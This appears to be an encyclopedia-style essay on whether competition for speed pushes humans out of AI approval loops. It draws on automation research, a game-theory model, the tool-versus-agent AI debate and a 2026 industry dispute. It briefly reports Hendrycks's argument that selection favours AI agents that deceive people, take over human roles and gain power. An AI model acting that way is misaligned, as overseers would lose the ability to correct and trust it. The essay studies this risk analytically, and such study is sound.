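# Competitive pressure to remove humans from AI decision loops for speed

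## What a person does in an AI decision loop

Many AI systems act only with a person's help. People start the task, keep it moving, and must agree before the system takes an action such as sending money, deleting a file or firing a weapon. This last role is called the approval step. According to a long-standing argument, the approval step cannot survive competition because people are slow, and a firm or army that drops it will beat rivals that keep it. Judging that argument requires a precise account of what the person contributes.

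Engineers call the cycle from incoming information to action and back to new information a loop. The phrase "human in the loop" goes back at least to 1965, when M.J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems by whether they contained a human. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) traces the phrase into American military policy, where officials added "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as machines took over more of the work.

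### One payment, three arrangements

Suppose a bank's software flags a transfer of 4,000 euros to an account the customer has never paid before. If the bank keeps a human in the loop, it holds the transfer until an analyst reviews and releases it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in this position a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without that person.

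With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while the analyst watches and can stop it. For example, it might release the payment after two minutes unless somebody objects, so the money goes out if the analyst is at lunch. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. On a quiet day, this analyst may do much the same work as one who must approve each payment. A well-known scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts the two arrangements only one step apart: at level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a change of kind, because the payment now goes through if the analyst does nothing, when before it would have been stopped.

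When the human is out of the loop, the software releases or rejects the transfer at once, and no one can intervene before the decision takes effect. People may still have chosen the thresholds beforehand, and someone may read the log the next morning. Baum and Laux count both activities as forms of being on the loop, since a person can still correct the process over time. Human Rights Watch was stricter in its 2012 report on autonomous weapons, classing weapons with very limited human supervision alongside those with none. The stricter usage is more helpful where speed is the issue, because reading the log afterward does not recover the money.

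A person's position also depends on which decision is meant. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop for driving the car and on the loop for keeping the distance. Baum and Laux describe a more automated car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Its driver is in the loop for the first decision, on the loop for the second and out of the loop for the third. A bank that advertises "a human in the loop" therefore tells its customers little unless it also names the decision.

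### Goal, persistence and approval

A person and an AI system that work as one unit form a human-AI composite. The person can supply three things. The first is the goal, which here is to stop fraud without delaying honest customers. The second is persistence, which means keeping the task going until it is done, over many steps such as pulling the account history, calling the customer and trying again the next day. The third is approval, the final yes or no.

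The bank can hand any of these to a machine and keep the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build such systems, describes software that works through a long task by itself, pauses before an irreversible step such as a purchase, emails a person and resumes once the person agrees. The software takes over persistence, while people keep the goal and approval. Under the handbook's rule for pausing, the system must ask if its estimated chance of success falls below a set threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Anyone who raises the limit or shortens the list moves some approval to the machine, and can do so gradually.

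The reverse is just as possible. An analyst might open every case and feed in the documents by hand, while the software's verdict takes effect without a signature. The person then provides the persistence, and approval is left to the software. Or the software might search old payments, choose a new pattern to pursue and build a case that no one at the bank had thought of, which an analyst then signs or refuses. In this example, the software has taken over part of the goal, but the person still approves.

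Essays by Holden Karnofsky and Gwern Branwen make a related distinction between tool AI, which gives advice that people act on, and agent AI, which acts by itself. A fraud score on the analyst's screen is a tool, while software that freezes the account is an agent. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction and notes that many products sold as "human in the loop" are really tools that assist a person who makes the decision. An agent with an approval step falls between the two. It can already carry out the whole action and only waits for permission, so the bank could remove the person by changing a setting, whereas turning a fraud score into an agent would take new engineering.

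### Latency and the faster cycle

Latency is the time between an event and the response to it. For a person reviewing a payment, it is minutes at best. The European Union has adopted rules requiring instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds, and the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds* lists up-to-date fraud detection among the safeguards. No analyst can open a file, read it and ring a customer in that time. Even some automatic checks take too long. According to Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, ten seconds is too short to screen each payment against sanctions lists, so the regulation has banks check their own customers against the lists at least once a day instead. Legislators set this pace for all banks that offer such transfers; it was not forced on them by a faster competitor.

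John Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefing slides he revised from the 1970s to the 1990s, is the usual reference for contests in which an opponent sets the pace. Boyd (1927–1997) was an American fighter pilot who later helped design the F-15 and F-16. He described a fighter's decision cycle as four activities (observe, orient, decide, act), known by their initials as the OODA loop. He wrote that to win, one should "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", or get inside their cycle.

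Boyd thought that acting faster also confuses the opponent. If one side acts again before the other has worked out what the first action meant, the slower side is always responding to a situation that no longer exists. Its understanding of events becomes inaccurate, and it overreacts to some things and underreacts to others. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, a later set of slides on Boyd's work, summarizes the result as ambiguity followed by panic, confusion and disorder.

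Boyd's starting point was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters did consistently well against MiG-15s. In *Agility wins* (2010), an article published by the operations research society INFORMS, the consultant Douglas Samuelson recounts that Boyd did not think differences in armament, speed, manoeuvrability and training explained the record. Boyd put much of it down to the F-86's cockpit, which gave the pilot a wide field of view, so he saw sooner where his opponent was and might go next.

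Many people have since reduced Boyd's idea to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Samuelson objects that Boyd knew bad decisions made quickly are no advantage, and Grant Hammond, in the introduction to the published slides, adds that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Boyd cites the Korean dogfights, the German attack on France in 1940 and an Israeli raid of 1976, and in all of them people made the decisions on both sides. The winners gained their speed from a better view, better planning or a looser chain of command. His work supports the claim that tempo can win fights. The claim that an organisation gains tempo by removing people is a separate one, and it depends on the machine's orientation being good enough.

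DiNapoli notes that many writers now treat Boyd's loop and the loop in "human in the loop" as the same thing. The latter, which comes from control engineering, is older and does not imply that faster is better.

### Present without being in control

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors. People were at the controls throughout, but the ship's touch-screen steering system was in a mode that let other stations take over the steering, and the crew had unintentionally transferred control from the helm to a neighbouring station. As they tried to get it back, the ship turned into the tanker's path. According to DiNapoli, the Navy's first investigation blamed the crew, and the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the system's design had made their errors more likely.

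*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions, all of which a person must meet to be an effective overseer. The person needs causal power, which for the bank analyst means a stop button that works before the money leaves. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the case and the system. They need self-control, including the ability to keep their attention on the work. They also need fitting intentions, which an analyst whose bonus depends on the number of cases cleared may not have. The crew of the *McCain* plainly lacked epistemic access and, for some crucial minutes, causal power.

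A person can lose control over a decision simply because the system asks too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an AI agent asks only after committing an irreversible action, the person has been notified but controls nothing. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some evidence that people notice when they have no real say. In its experiment with a simulated drone crash, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how people feel, but it should matter to an organisation that relies on its overseers to take responsibility.

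Approval is nominal when a person gives it too fast, or with too little information, to catch errors. If the fraud software sends an analyst 600 flagged payments in an eight-hour shift, an analyst who takes no breaks has 48 seconds for each. The analyst is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since no payment moves without the click. But they argue that a person who clicks "approve" every time without real judgement isn't overseeing anything, and that someone on the loop with the time and authority to intervene may protect customers better.

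Organisations have reasons to keep a nominal approver anyway. DiNapoli cites the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles that a human in the loop can play, including correcting errors, taking the blame, slowing things down and preserving a job. The law can add another reason, because the European data protection regulation gives people certain rights only where a decision rests "solely" on automated processing, so any human involvement may put a system outside those provisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for the habit of mentioning a human to make a system sound safe.

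Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. It can affect even an analyst who has plenty of time. For example, after the software has been right all morning, an analyst may follow its suggestion to release a payment even though the payee's name does not match the account.

A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that human-AI combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two lowered performance where the AI was better than the person and raised performance otherwise. A defence of human approval based purely on accuracy therefore weakens as AI improves. But the review compares combinations with the best single performer, which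 a bank may not be able to identify in advance, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an approval step catches rare, very costly mistakes, which is often its purpose.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and flight decks where designers had automated normal operation and left a person to watch and to take over when something went wrong. She argued that the automation wears away the skills this person needs.

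Bainbridge observes that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator also needs a feel for what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it, but someone called to an emergency does not have that time, even though the work is hardest then. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

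Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing them. Bainbridge called it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them if designers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), extend her argument to people who supervise AI agents.

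Bainbridge wrote that if a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even when that is not the most efficient way. Real oversight therefore requires accepting slower decisions. She still saw some remedies, proposing a period of manual control in every shift or practice on simulators, and remarked that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also expected people to stay involved for reasons other than efficiency, such as the public's refusal to accept some dangerous systems without a human in them.

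### The open question

Many practitioners expect a move away from requiring human approval. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry spoke of building confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, gave a different reason in 2020, when he told a Senate committee that the military should make the same shift to decide fast enough. Another interviewee, who worked on defence surveillance, said that national law rules out this shift for lethal decisions, however capable the system becomes, because it makes a human responsible for them.

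## The argument that faster rivals force the human out

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might lose control of machines simply by being slow. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to matter, just as a driver who sees a wall may hit it before reaching the brake.

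An off switch does not solve this, because someone who cannot follow what a machine is doing will not know when to stop it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because nothing tells him where his limbs are. That realization can come months too late. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory sets it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

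Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. A cautious owner could achieve that by slowing the machine down. But according to the argument from competition, this owner would lose to a rival who did not slow theirs.

### Tool AI and its critics

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested how people might use very capable AI and still make every decision themselves. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that the institute, a research group worried about AI escaping human control, had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He wrote that in most software, programmers can separate working out the best action from carrying it out, and he expected the same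 of far more capable AI. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, classified the proposal as a kind of oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions.

The objection from speed came up in the comments on Karnofsky's post, where the participants included Gwern Branwen. A tool that acts only through a person reading a screen is as slow as that person, so anyone seeking an advantage has a reason to connect it directly to the world. One commenter imagined a tool advising a human stock trader and expected it to lose to automated traders that act within milliseconds. Another pointed out that human traders were still making money and would presumably make more with a clever adviser. The reply was that only algorithms could compete at the shortest timescales, while people with tools still dominated at much longer ones. On that view, the argument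 applies only where the competition is fast enough.

Gwern developed the case, partly on economic grounds, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and revised since. Gwern argues that people will pay more for a system that takes them to their destination than for one that only gives driving directions, because their goal is to arrive. And if a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process. Gwern mentions chess played by teams of people and programs, and the trading firm Knight Capital, as signs of where this pressure leads.

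The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, the Go program, began by predicting the moves in human games. It then played against itself, reached positions no human game had contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength. This supports letting AI act during training but has less bearing on the approval step, since a company could train an agent this way and still make it wait for permission in use. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure will always be there.

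In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extended the argument from single contests to whole populations of firms and armies. He wrote that natural selection operates wherever systems vary and compete. Companies and militaries try different AI systems, keep the ones that do well and copy what works for others. Over time this favours agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, even if nobody set out to build such agents. Hendrycks did not think this outcome was inevitable, and he proposed designing the motivations of AI agents with care, limiting what they may do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

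An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, made the same case for cyber defence in 2026. It argues that AI can shrink the time spent observing and orienting in Boyd's cycle to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. Its evidence comes from the Zero Day Clock, which cybersecurity researchers maintain to track the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. This time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. If a defender's AI writes a fix and then waits for someone to review it, the attacker may already be inside.

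These figures show that attackers have become faster, but they don't measure how much of a defender's delay comes from the reviewer, because a repair also has to pass tests and reach every affected machine. The piece says only that adversaries "may not" accept the human speed limit, and it limits its case to a narrow class of decisions. It argues that people still add real value in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis.

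### What Amdahl's law implies

Gwern's claim about the trader rests on a rule that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for computers that divide work among several processors. If p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a machine takes 60 seconds to prepare a decision and a person takes another 60 to check it. The machine's share of the total time, p, is 0.5. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 0.6 seconds. The person still needs 60, so the total falls from 120 seconds to 60.6, and the overall speedup, S, is 1.98. Even an infinitely fast machine would only bring S to 2. If the company also drops the check, the decision takes 0.6 seconds, and the process is 200 times faster than at the start.

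The temptation to drop the check therefore grows as the machine improves. Removing the person would have made the process twice as fast before the upgrade, but makes it 101 times as fast afterward, even though the person works exactly as before.

The law assumes that every decision waits for the same full check, but a company has other choices. It could hire a hundred reviewers to work in parallel. It could then handle a hundred times as many decisions, but each customer would still wait a minute, so this would help the company compete on volume but not on latency. Or the company could send one decision in a hundred to a reviewer and let the rest through. The average time would then be 1.2 seconds, 100 times faster than the original process. How much safety this preserves depends on whether the company can tell in advance which decisions are risky.

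### What a check is worth

Speed is only one side of the ledger. A check also prevents losses, and its value per decision is the machine's error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer catches, times the loss from each error that gets through. As an illustration, take a machine that errs in 0.1% of decisions, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, and a loss of $50,000 each time one slips past:

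0.001 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $30

A one-minute check by a reviewer paid $40 an hour costs about 67 cents. At that price, the check is worth keeping unless the delay costs more than about $29 per decision. Most businesses would lose less than that, but some traders would lose much more.

If the machine makes a tenth as many errors, the check is worth $3. If the machine stays the same but a tired reviewer catches only 10% of errors, it is worth $5. These changes tend to happen together, because people who rarely see an error pay less attention, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. With both changes, the check is worth 50 cents and no longer covers the reviewer's pay, even if waiting costs nothing.

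The Cipher Brief gives an example of a low catch rate that involves no AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. To satisfy Pentagon rules, it hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes, but the escorts often did not understand the code they were entering. The Cipher Brief calls this kind of arrangement the worst of both options, because the organisation accepts the delay but gets almost no protection.

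The check can stay just as valuable as the machine improves, because companies tend to trust a better system with larger decisions. If errors become ten times rarer but each one causes ten times the loss, the check is worth $30 again. Averages are also a poor guide when a single error could ruin the company or start a war.

A company has less reason to keep a human check when others bear most of the loss from its errors. Suppose it pays for only a tenth of the damage, and customers or strangers bear the rest. A check that prevents $30 of harm then saves the company only $3, so the company will drop it if waiting for the check costs $5 in lost business. Part of that $5 isn't a loss to society, because the business goes to a rival.

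### A game between two companies

Two hypothetical payment companies each handle a million decisions a year, and each earns $20 million when both check every decision. If only one drops the check, its faster service takes $10 million of profit from the other. Dropping the check also lets through additional errors that cost $30 per decision, or $30 million a year. The company that drops it pays a tenth of that, or $3 million. The table shows each company's profit in millions of dollars, without counting reviewers' pay.

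| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | A earns 20, B earns 20 | A earns 10, B earns 27 |
| A drops the check | A earns 27, B earns 10 | A earns 17, B earns 17 |

If B keeps the check, A earns 27 by dropping it and 20 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 17 by dropping it too and only 10 by keeping it. A therefore does better without the check whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both drop it and earn 17 each, when they could have earned 20 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People outside the game fare much worse than the companies, since they bear $54 million of losses a year.

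Liability changes the best choice. If courts make each company pay for all the harm its errors cause, a company that drops the check alone earns nothing (20 + 10 − 30), and if both drop it, each loses $10 million. Each company then does better by keeping the check, whether or not its rival does the same. The best choice changes when a company pays for a third of the harm, because its share then equals the $10 million it gains from speed.

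But liability requires that someone can trace the harm to the company. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, so they fail when the cause lies in thousands of interactions among AI agents. He adds that people can gradually lose effective control even when each handover of a task is rational. A company with too little money to pay for a disaster also has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

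A binding rule works even if no one can trace a particular harm. In this game, a fine of more than $7 million a year for dropping the check would be enough, because the company gains $10 million from speed and pays $3 million for errors. The rule has to bind both companies, because if it binds only A, A earns $10 million while B earns $27 million. A company may therefore sincerely ask for a rule that covers everyone and fight one that covers only itself. The regulator must also look at the quality of the check. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after two seconds satisfies a rule that requires only a signature, and the process still runs 46 times faster than the original.

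Companies that compete year after year might keep human review without a rule requiring it, if each expects its rivals to retaliate for dropping it. For this to work, they must be able to tell whether their rivals still review cases. A company can easily measure how fast a rival responds, but it will find it harder to learn whether a person there reads the cases or approves them unread.

### Four conditions

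The calculations above show when competition for speed pushes a person out of the loop. Four conditions must hold:

1. Being faster than rivals pays. Without this, the companies in the game gain nothing by dropping the check.
2. The person is the slowest step. If a decision waits two days for a bank transfer or a laboratory test, removing a one-minute review hardly changes the total.
3. The decider loses less from missed errors than from delay. What counts is the decider's own share of the loss, which may be far smaller than the harm.
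4. No rule binds all rivals. A rule counts only if someone enforces it and if it reaches every competitor that matters.

The conditions describe a pressure that people can resist for a time, though doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The conditions also concern only speed. A company may remove a reviewer to save wages, or because the machine has become more accurate than the person, even if no rival is competing with the company on speed.

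### Objections and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen answered Hendrycks in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked for a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics both have many, and found it odd that Hendrycks would put the chance of doom above 80% based on verbal arguments. Cowen wanted any model to reflect that people will use and recommend the AIs that please them, which should make AIs evolve to please. He also thought people could treat an AI like an employee and write contracts that reward it for good work.

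The game above is a small model of the narrower claim about approval. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a full economic model of a similar trap, in which firms replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings, but its laid-off workers also buy less from other firms, so rivals bear part of the cost. The firms automate more than is good for them as a group, even though they all foresee the result, and more competition can make this worse. In the model, a tax on automation corrects the problem. The two payment companies go wrong for the same reason, since each passes on part of the cost of its decision.

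Cowen's point about AIs that please people is a strong argument against Hendrycks's prediction of deceptive and power-seeking agents, but a much weaker reason to expect the human approval step to survive. The customer who picks the faster payment service is pleased with it, and the harm may fall on someone else. Contracts have a similar limit, because they may align an AI with the company that uses it, and that company may want to remove the approval step.

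Others object to the Darwinian analogy. Mutations in nature are random, while engineers change AI systems on purpose and can discard a dangerous design before it spreads, so the process looks more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild. Selection also needs many competitors and many generations, but there are few large armies and they seldom fight each other. One reply is that breeders select for what sells, and have produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Another is that competition can put pressure on firms and armies without destroying any of them, since a general who expects a rival to automate may automate first. But the general can be wrong about the rival, and two armies might then both give up their human checks because each mistakenly expected the other to do so.

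Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He accepted that agents would be useful and that people need not always be in the loop. But he thought most of the intelligence would come from very large models trained to predict fixed data, with a light layer on top to turn them into a product. He estimated that the predictive model accounts for 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot such as GPT-3.5. If he is right, his argument weakens Gwern's claim that agency makes AI smarter. It does not affect the claim about speed, because a company can attach a predictive model to a trading account and let it trade.

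An AI system can also have more freedom than a tool that only advises and less than an agent that may do anything. Trading programs, for example, act without approval, but their owners restrict them to certain kinds of orders. Such limits take no time at the moment of decision, so a firm can keep them even when competitors move too fast to allow a human check, but they can stop only the errors that somebody foresaw.

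In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. A company whose agent deletes customers' files or pays the wrong people will lose to a slower company whose agent does not. Their argument implies that the third condition often fails, which is probably true in ordinary commerce, where an angry customer can leave. They accept that industries have raced to the bottom on safety when companies could push the cost onto others, and they expect regulation to end such races as it has before, which is also the game's result. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where regulation is hardest to achieve.

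### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly over how much authority people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), by Madison Mills, appeared in Axios on 25 November. It reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with the company's internal discussions. It also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if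 they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had been publicly supporting human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

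Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest he believed that people should surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Castro writes that Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

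Most of this dispute is about whether a handover would be good. The argument from competition predicts one even if everybody thinks it would be bad, and only the remark about autonomous weapons, among those Mills collected, argues this way. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government also does not protect the human approval step, because that step is part of a task. In a second report by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei calls more freedom for AI in tasks "clearly desirable in many cases", though he adds that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI by itself. He also accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The charge is serious if the argument from competition is right, because companies under the same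 pressure would be expected to build similar products whatever their leaders say.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputes the prediction. He calls the belief that machines will inevitably displace people the industry's "silent consensus" and says he despises it. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is fair evidence against a fast timetable, but weaker evidence about human approval steps, because workers can keep their jobs and still lose the final say over decisions. Ball said it would count against his view if autonomous AI companies started to beat human ones.

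*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that several of the same executives had already backed a coordinated slowdown of AI development in September 2026, under a rule that would bind them all. Amodei's plan, the most detailed, would give outside evaluators the same access as employees at the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this. The plan would also have democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones, though Amodei acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be difficult.

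## Chess teams of humans and engines

The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's errors the person catches, and few banks or armies can measure that. It is easier to measure in chess, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Since 1998, some events have let people play with the help of engines, programs that search for the best move. Players call a person and an engine working together a centaur, and a centaur's results against engines playing alone show how much the person still adds.

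### Kasparov's experiment

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he then wondered what would happen if people and machines played as partners. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match of what he called "advanced chess". Each player had a PC with an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games.

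The players still chose every move. The engine showed them where a move would lead, which protected them from tactical blunders and left them free to think about strategy. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers, but the León match ended 3–3. He concluded that the engine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are weak evidence, though it makes sense that an engine would help the player who is worse at calculation more. Kasparov also thought the games were far from perfect, because the clock left the players little time to consult their engines.

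### Two amateurs in 2005

In 2005 the website Playchess.com, which normally tried to catch players who used computers, held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it under the name ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three ordinary computers, and their opponents included grandmasters rated 1,000 points above them. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind should score about one point in 300 games. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and his own computers.

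The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They began each decision with usually three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among the engines. Each man explored different lines, and then they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had learned how each program evaluated particular kinds of position. They also tried to see past the point where an engine's search stopped, since it could miss a danger just beyond that point.

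They did much of their work before the games. For the third game of the final, they switched to an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of games on the site's engine server. After sixteen moves they had more time on the clock than at the start, because the rules added 15 seconds per move and they already knew what to play. Later they passed over a pawn move that nearly every engine ranked first. They moved the queen instead, to make Dobrov misplace his own queen, and went on to win.

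Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat both strong players with a poor one and a strong computer playing alone. But Cramton and Stephen were weak only when they played without machines. They were expert at running engines, the skill the tournament tested. In notes ChessBase published on a later talk, Kasparov says the ideal partner is a decent player who guides the machine and doesn't use it to back up his own ideas.

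Unaided machines did badly in 2005. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that the last one left in the late rounds lost heavily to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. The special-purpose chess computer Hydra failed to qualify. A year later, however, a team driven by Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006).

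### How the advantage shrank

The best figures on centaurs against engines come from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report by the director of a 30-entrant tournament. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Sixteen always played as centaurs. Nine others usually did, but let an engine play alone when they were busy.

After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unaided engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. If the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a lead that large about 7% of the time. The centaurs had also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with an equal share of each colour they could have expected about 54%. This is a small advantage, and some of it may have come from better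 hardware, because the rules did not require the two sides to use equal computers.

By this time the person was mostly managing the engines. Nickel lists the useful interventions, such as deciding how long to analyse, comparing programs, looking further into critical lines and choosing between moves that the engine rated equal. These took time, while an unaided engine played its opening moves instantly from a prepared book, gained time on the clock and went on analysing while its opponent thought. It also never entered a wrong move or misread an evaluation.

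People could also trust the engine too much. In one of Nickel's examples, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw. Günes deferred to them and entered an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, had seen more than the engines did, noticing the strength of the check while Günes was still thinking. Günes spent three and a half minutes on his move. On a test machine, the engine Stockfish later found the winning move in three minutes, but another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to show the first sign that the position might not be a draw.

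By 2017 centaurs had almost no advantage over engines playing alone. A participant writing as Ozymandias compiled unofficial standings for a $20,000 tournament in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds, two entrants listed as engines led with 11.5 points, half a point ahead of the best centaurs. Around 89% of games were draws. Ozymandias later accepted in *$20,000 ICUC* that a centaur still played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength". Another participant, Jef Kaan, disagreed, and thought that Stockfish still misjudged some positions and that a centaur could follow a hunch and pick an attacking move suggested by a different engine.

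By then, the human step could lose points but hardly ever gained any. With nearly every game drawn, a single mouse slip could turn a draw into a loss and lose half a point, which was the gap between the leaders and the best centaurs. Thomas Zipproth, who built a widely used book of opening moves, warned in the same thread that mouse slips, lost connections and missed games would dominate the results. Ozymandias had to discount such games to estimate how well anyone had played.

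In these tournaments, a player who ran out of time lost, but moving sooner than necessary earned nothing. The human was the slowest part of the team. No rule required human approval, and each entrant bore the full consequences of its own delays and errors, so entrants had good reason to keep the human involved for as long as this won more points than it lost. As the engines improved, human involvement came to win almost no extra points, but it could still lose them through delay or error.

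### Days to think

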